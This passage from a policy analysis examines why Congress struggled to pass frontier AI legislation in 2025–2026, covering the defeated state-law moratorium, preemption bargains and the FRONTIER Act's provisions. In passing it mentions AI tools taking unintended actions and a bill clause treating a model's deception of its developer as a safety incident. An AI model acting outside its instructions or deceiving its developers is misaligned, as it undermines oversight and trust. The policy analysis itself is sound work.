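Republican leaders were less alarmed. Johnson called the industry's fears overstated and warned that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its lead over China. Trump called the danger a "hoax". In the Senate, Thune was still negotiating with Klobuchar over a bill that built on one they had moved through committee in the previous Congress, but he wondered whether it would get "any traction". John Barrasso, who counts votes for the leadership as Republican whip, saw nothing ready for a vote. Cruz said the Commerce Committee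 was working toward a possible markup if it could find bipartisan agreement. Cantwell, whose support would have helped most in reaching that agreement, was not in the negotiations. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that the party's senators had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September.

By the next day, the window for action before the midterms was "essentially shut", according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The House had not acted when it left for a six-week recess that lasted until after Election Day.

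In the House, the obstacle was mainly unwillingness. Johnson controlled the schedule and didn't want a bill. Members never voted, so we can't tell whether the House chose not to legislate or failed to carry out what a majority wanted. The Senate also had a capacity problem. Majority Leader Thune wanted some kind of law, as did most of the Democrats whose votes he would have needed, but they had not agreed on a text. The Senate also had only a week or two left, and determined opponents can delay even a popular bill for about that long by forcing two rounds of cloture.

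But two weeks is too short to fairly test any legislature's speed. The twelve months before are better evidence, because S. 2938 had been available since the previous September. A committee could have held a markup, reconsidered the threshold and had a bill ready when the warnings came.

### Most bills fail

*Congress wrestles with AI development* (Bullis, 2026) reported that members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow. Almost none became law, but in recent Congresses only about 2% of all bills have. If there were 50 AI bills and each had a 2% chance, the expected number of laws would be one, and the probability of none would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. This calculation is crude, since bills on one subject tend to succeed or fail together, and leaders often fold a successful bill into a larger one, which a simple count misses. Still, Congress has passed roughly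 as few AI laws as we should expect from how rarely it passes bills on any subject.

The eleven AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 and then stalled are stronger evidence for the pessimists, because they had already passed the stage where most bills fail.

Congress has shown that it can regulate a narrower AI harm. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Hawley and Blumenthal had also demanded a ban on these deepfakes in their framework. Cruz and Klobuchar first introduced the bill in June 2024, eleven months before it became law. The Senate passed it that December, but it lapsed in the House, and the two senators reintroduced it in January 2025. The Senate then passed it without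 a recorded vote, and the House passed it by 409 to 2.

The act had advantages that a frontier AI bill lacks. Its victims were identifiable people, many of them teenagers, who could describe what had happened to them. Members could recognize the harm without a new test, and the president's wife campaigned for the bill. But the act faced the same veto points as a frontier AI bill, and Trump, Johnson, Thune and Cruz were all in their posts when it became law. Congress can act within a year when leaders want an AI law and members can recognize the harm.

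### Crises, must-pass bills and voters

Optimists expect a crisis to produce the agreement that Congress now lacks. Solender points to the Congress of 2021 and 2022, which worked during the pandemic and in the aftermath of the attack on the Capitol. It passed $1.2 trillion in infrastructure spending, a $280 billion law on semiconductors and research, and the first major gun safety law in decades, all with votes from both parties. The gun law best shows how fast Congress can act, since President Joe Biden signed it about a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas.

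But Biden wanted all three of those laws and Trump doesn't want this one, so a crisis would have to change either Trump's mind or the minds of enough Republicans to override his veto. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks it could, and told Reuters that "The probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate", according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Accepting this argument also means accepting part of the third premise, because a law that needs a disaster to pass comes too late for that disaster, and the worst harms these bills address might leave little opportunity to legislate afterwards. The argument is more reassuring if the first serious incident is small, but the hacking incidents that Hawley and Blumenthal cited were already serious and did not lead to a vote.

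Mills also mentions must-pass bills. The annual defense authorization bill is the usual candidate, and the only veto that Congress overrode in Trump's first term was of one of these bills. But adding a provision to the bill doesn't guarantee that it becomes law. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defense bill that would have made chip companies offer their advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Negotiators from the two chambers dropped that provision from the final text in December. From January, Democrats will lead the negotiations for both chambers, which makes a repeat less likely, but they will still need some Republican votes in the Senate.

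Public opinion is a reason to think Congress could agree on a law in time. In an October 2026 Reuters poll, most voters thought that the administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and they wanted new regulations. But voters who want regulations may not choose candidates on that basis, and AI was rarely the headline issue of the midterm campaign, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). A Republican senator who ignores the poll may therefore not lose many votes.

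Democrats have other AI priorities. Two days after the election, Schumer listed the effect of data centers on household energy bills among the subjects for 2027. Trahan plans bills on liability and on independent evaluation of leading models. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, campaigned for an independent AI agency. Some of these proposals could compete with a frontier AI bill for floor time, but a package that also lowered electricity costs might attract votes that a safety bill alone could not.

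The new majorities can investigate without Trump's agreement. Committees can compel testimony, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to appear under oath. In October, Zoe Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked five companies to report cases in which their AI tools had taken unintended actions. From January, they can issue subpoenas if the answers are poor. Investigations place no limits on developers, but they could give Congress some of the evidence that S. 2938 was meant to provide.

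### A committee for AI

Several Democrats think the committee system itself is too slow. Lieu has privately urged party leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI in the House. John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed one for the Senate on 19 November 2026, in a letter to the two candidates for majority leader. A select committee is a panel that a chamber sets up for a particular subject, usually for a limited time. Hickenlooper wrote that the panel should have the power and resources to help the Senate keep pace with AI, and work alongside the existing committees (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

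Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer for the leadership, preferred a joint committee with members from both chambers. He said the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The joint committee would draft bipartisan legislation and hear from a range of experts, since AI affects the work of every standing committee. Van Hollen also wanted to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which would address the shortage of knowledge more directly than a new panel of legislators would.

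Neither kind of committee seems likely to speed up a law. Select and joint committees usually cannot send bills to the floor, so their proposals go back to the standing committees, whose chairs tend to guard their jurisdiction. A new panel with the power to send bills to the floor could become one more place to stop them. The House tried something similar in 2024, when Obernolte and Lieu led a bipartisan task force on AI. It published 89 recommendations that December, but two years later Congress still had no frontier AI law. The task force may have helped indirectly, since both leaders later sponsored frontier AI bills with a member of the other party.

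A special committee would help most if the main obstacle is scattered expertise and jurisdiction, as Schumer believed when he set up the Insight Forums, but it would not help against a veto.

Schumer won the leadership vote 38 to 12 on 1 December, ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026) reported. A week earlier, a spokesperson told Newsweek that Schumer was already preparing an AI agenda with the incoming chairs of the existing committees, so that Democrats could "hit the ground running" in January.

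## State AI laws and the price of a federal rule

The pessimists' fourth premise is that when Congress acts, it may remove state rules without replacing them. The House voted to do that in May 2025, but the Senate blocked the proposal six weeks later by 99 votes to 1.

### The moratorium of 2025

The House Energy and Commerce Committee put the moratorium into that year's reconciliation bill, a package of tax cuts and spending that Trump wanted. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The committee exempted laws that make AI easier to deploy and general laws that treat AI like any other technology. It proposed no federal safety duties in exchange. The House passed the package on 22 May by 215 to 214.

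On 3 June Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted yes, said she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no if she had. That one switched vote would have defeated the package. Her oversight differs from the technical ignorance described in the first premise, because nobody has to understand machine learning to recognize a ban on state laws. The moratorium's text had been public for more than a week, but it took up about two pages of a bill of over a thousand, and members had other reasons to vote for the rest.

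The Byrd rule was an obstacle to the moratorium in the Senate, because a flat ban on state laws has little to do with the federal budget. Cruz rewrote the moratorium so that states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws if they wanted funds from a $42 billion federal broadband program. After the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what the rules allow, asked for changes, Cruz said the condition applied only to a new $500 million. Cantwell and other critics thought the wording still put the larger sum at risk.

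Meanwhile, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had written to Congress opposing the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt state laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. But the exemptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and opponents argued that this condition would nullify them. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision.

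The Senate voted to remove Cruz's provision at about four in the morning on 1 July, during a long series of votes on amendments. Cruz himself voted to remove it, and only Tillis voted to keep it.

### Three readings of the vote

The vote against the moratorium shows that the AI industry can lose to a large coalition, but it does not show that Congress can regulate the industry. Opponents of the moratorium often cite the vote as proof that Congress can resist the industry. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had reportedly lobbied for the moratorium, and they lost. But the industry was divided, and Anthropic's chief executive had publicly argued against the moratorium. Senators who opposed it also had powerful allies, including governors of their own party.

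A second reading, which fits the events better, is that Congress showed only that it can block legislation. Removing the provision took one simple-majority vote and left existing law unchanged, whereas a safety law would have to get past every veto point. The senators who voted to keep state laws in force did not agree on what a federal law should contain, and many still don't.

The third reading is that the contest was closer than the tally suggests, and the sequence of events supports this too. The House had passed the moratorium, the parliamentarian had allowed a version of it, and two days before the vote Cruz had a deal with one of its main Republican critics. Opponents needed 51 votes, which meant all 47 Democrats and four Republicans. Hawley and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had already objected, and Blackburn brought the number of Republican opponents to at least three. Once the provision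 was sure to lose, its supporters had little reason to go on record for it. The Senate never voted on the compromise, so nobody knows how many senators would have accepted five years instead of ten.

The vote also doesn't show what senators think of preemption in general. The moratorium would have suspended state laws and offered nothing in return, and Blackburn said she objected because Congress should not block the states before passing protections of its own. A senator could agree with her and still vote for a federal rule that overrides state laws.

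The vote had large consequences for frontier AI, because the original moratorium would have made state laws on the catastrophic risks of frontier models unenforceable until 2035. No state had enacted such a law in July 2025. California's governor signed one on 29 September, the day Hawley introduced S. 2938, and New York and Illinois followed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

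### The defense bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, through the annual defense authorization bill. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise looked for a way to add preemption to the bill, and Trump publicly called for a single federal standard, either in the defense bill or in a separate bill. Attorneys general and several prominent Republicans objected again. In early December Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the best place for preemption, and the final text left it out. Negotiators also dropped the Senate's provision on AI chips, which would have restrained companies.

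Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States on the list could lose some of their broadband money, the same means of pressure Cruz had chosen in June. The president cannot repeal a state law by order, however, and New York's governor signed that state's frontier AI law later that month.

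The order also committed the administration to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state AI laws, except those on child safety, according to EducationCounsel's *E-Update for December 22, 2025* (2025). Members who wanted safety rules could therefore offer the president limits on state laws in exchange.

### The bargain of 2026

Obernolte and Trahan made the first detailed offer in June 2026 with a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists four titles in the draft. Only the first dealt with frontier models, and the others covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The table compares the draft with three later proposals.

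| Proposal | Companies it covers | Main duties | Enforcement | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, hire auditors and licensed verifiers | CAISI administers; federal and state attorneys general sue | Preempts laws on AI development for three years |
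| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Similar, with verifiers only for the largest developers | A new Commerce official administers; federal and state attorneys general sue; emergency orders | Preempts state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Makers of the most capable models | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Government can block a release; companies can appeal to a court | Overrides state AI laws |
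| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Frontier labs | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks | Civil penalties and emergency authority | Federal floor |

#### The June draft

The sponsors claimed to be raising state safety rules to the national level. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as laws the draft would "federalize". It lists only two other California laws as ones the draft would preempt, one on summaries of training data and part of one on watermarks. Roll Call noted that the draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing and preempting. A state would lose its own frontier law under either label, though its attorney general could enforce the federal version. State laws on the use of AI would survive, as would lawsuits under general rules such as product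 liability.

The three-year limit on preemption was a real concession. When it expired, states would regain their powers while the federal duties stayed in place, so companies that wanted to keep a single standard would have to ask Congress for a new law. Permanent preemption would instead leave it to people who want stricter rules to seek a new law.

The draft satisfied neither side. The House Democrats' commission on AI rejected it within hours because it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the preemption, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Scalise favored preemption but preferred to wait for a bill from the Energy and Commerce Committee.

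#### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier part as a separate bill. They had narrowed the preemption from all state laws on AI development to three subjects, so California's law on training data would seem to survive. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026) gives no expiry date for the preemption, so the states would lose less authority, but perhaps permanently. The summary also leaves unclear whether existing laws on those subjects would stand. It describes a ban on "new substantive obligations", which suggests they would, but then describes the clause as aimed at the California, New York and Illinois statutes.

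The bill's duties grow with the size of the company:

- Every developer of a frontier model must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when it releases it, and must tell the government about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
- Large developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year.
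- Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire a licensed verification organization, which assesses whether the framework is good enough and reports at least every six months.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding, and the company could challenge the order in court. A company that broke an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, so the section would also limit the president.

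California's statute grants no such power. On paper, then, the FRONTIER Act would give the public more protection from frontier AI risk than it would remove, and the fourth premise describes the 2025 moratorium much better than this bill.

#### The Senate draft

In September, Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar instead proposed a draft that would have given developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company that fully followed its own framework could still breach this duty if the framework was careless. The government could block an unsafe model before release, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets it intervene only when a catastrophe is imminent. According to Stan, the negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.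 They published no text, so it is impossible to judge whether the new duties justified overriding state AI laws.

#### The November proposals

After the election, federal proposals left states more room to regulate AI. In November, Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act to set a federal floor, which states could exceed, and added corrective orders. On 19 November, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released the outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy praised it for leaving room for "Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy's support shows that Republicans still disagree among themselves about preemption, as they did in 2025.

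These two proposals are easier for Democrats to support than the earlier ones, but they give Trump nothing he sought in his executive order. To enact a floor, Democrats would need his signature or enough Republican votes in both chambers to override a veto. Trump is more likely to sign a bill with some preemption, so the bargain will probably return in 2027.

### One rule or fifty

Sponsors of preemption want a single national standard. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) repeats the case for one from their summary. A company trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere, so a rule about training in one large state governs the whole country, including people who can't vote there. Some relevant knowledge, such as how to build a nuclear weapon, is classified, and only the federal government can test models for it. If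 several states could order changes to the same model, their orders might conflict.

The argument about the cost of complying with state laws is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. Supporters of the moratorium often cited the more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, but most state bills fail, as do most bills in Congress. Three states have enacted frontier laws, and those laws are very similar. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said it focuses on only a "handful of companies". Firms that spend billions of dollars on AI can afford to file three similar reports. The cost matters more under laws like California's on training data, which applies to start-ups as well as large companies, but such laws have little to do with catastrophic risk.

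The main argument against preemption is that state laws are the only binding rules in the country written for frontier AI risk. In a coalition letter, ARI and others asked senators not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". Brad Carson, ARI's president, told Roll Call in June that states had been a "backstop" for two decades while Congress stalled. If a preemptive federal standard proved too weak or became outdated, states could not act until Congress passed another law to correct it.

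The FRONTIER Act would give large developers a year after enactment to publish their frameworks. If a law displaced state rules immediately but started federal duties a year later, companies would have no binding framework requirement in between. Congress could avoid this gap with one sentence that delays preemption until the federal duties begin.

The dispute is partly about whether the federal regulator will work. A national rule with a capable regulator would be better than three state laws, because the regulator could draw on classified tests and stop a dangerous model. If the regulator is weak, a federal floor would do little harm because the state laws would remain, but preemption could leave the public with less protection than it has now.

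### How good are the drafts?

Capitol Releases quoted Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, as calling the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though Bullock also saw flaws in it.

Much of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows a good grasp of the subject. It covers models that a company uses internally and never releases. It counts a model's deception of its developer as a safety incident, unless an evaluation was designed to provoke it. The tiers also improve on the June draft, which considered only revenue, so a company with billions from investors and few sales could have avoided the main duties. The July bill lowers the revenue threshold to $50 million, though a company that sold nothing would still not have to publish a framework.

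Some of the bill's mistakes are clerical. It repeatedly cites definitions by letter, although they are numbered. The letters match the numbers in order (subsection (l), the twelfth letter, fits definition 12), so someone probably changed the numbering without updating the references. A mistake in the definition of an affiliate is more serious. The definition covers companies that control each other "through an intermediary", so read literally it leaves out a subsidiary that a company owns directly. This matters because the tiers are based on the combined revenue and spending of affiliates.

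Other problems concern substance:

- **The threshold moves only one way.** The bill tells the new official to take account of better training methods, which are a reason to lower the 10²⁶ threshold, but allows only increases.
- **The safety standard is a balance.** Risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier who expected enormous benefits could accept a considerable chance of disaster, and the bill gives no method for comparing the two.
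- **Verifiers mostly advise.** A developer must describe how it intends to respond to a verifier's recommendations, but the bill leaves it to later regulations to decide when corrective action is mandatory. Short of an emergency, the government would have few ways to insist. The corrective orders in Trahan's revision address this weakness.

The main concern in the post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* is the regulator itself. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, license the verifiers and read the incident reports, but the bill creates the position in one line of its definitions. It provides no budget and no special power to hire experts, and the official would not need Senate confirmation, unlike other under secretaries of commerce. The June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year, nearly seven times its current $15 million,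 and let it pay technical staff above the normal federal scale.

The under secretary would have 180 days to issue the main regulations. If the bill became law at the start of March 2027, they would be due in late August. Even if the first verifier got its license that day, the largest developers would have until August 2028 to hire one. The office would probably take longer if it first had to find staff and money. State attorneys general could sue companies that broke the federal rules, which is some protection against a passive administration. But they could not write the missing regulations, and a federal lawsuit would put their own cases on hold.

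These defects are poor evidence that Congress cannot understand frontier AI. Two members from different parties, with outside advice, wrote a serious bill, narrowed its preemption in seven weeks and fixed some of its weaknesses by November. Committees are meant to find the remaining errors, and the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two of them on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). A markup could correct a definition in an afternoon, but finding the regulator a budget would be harder because it also requires the agreement of the members who control federal spending.
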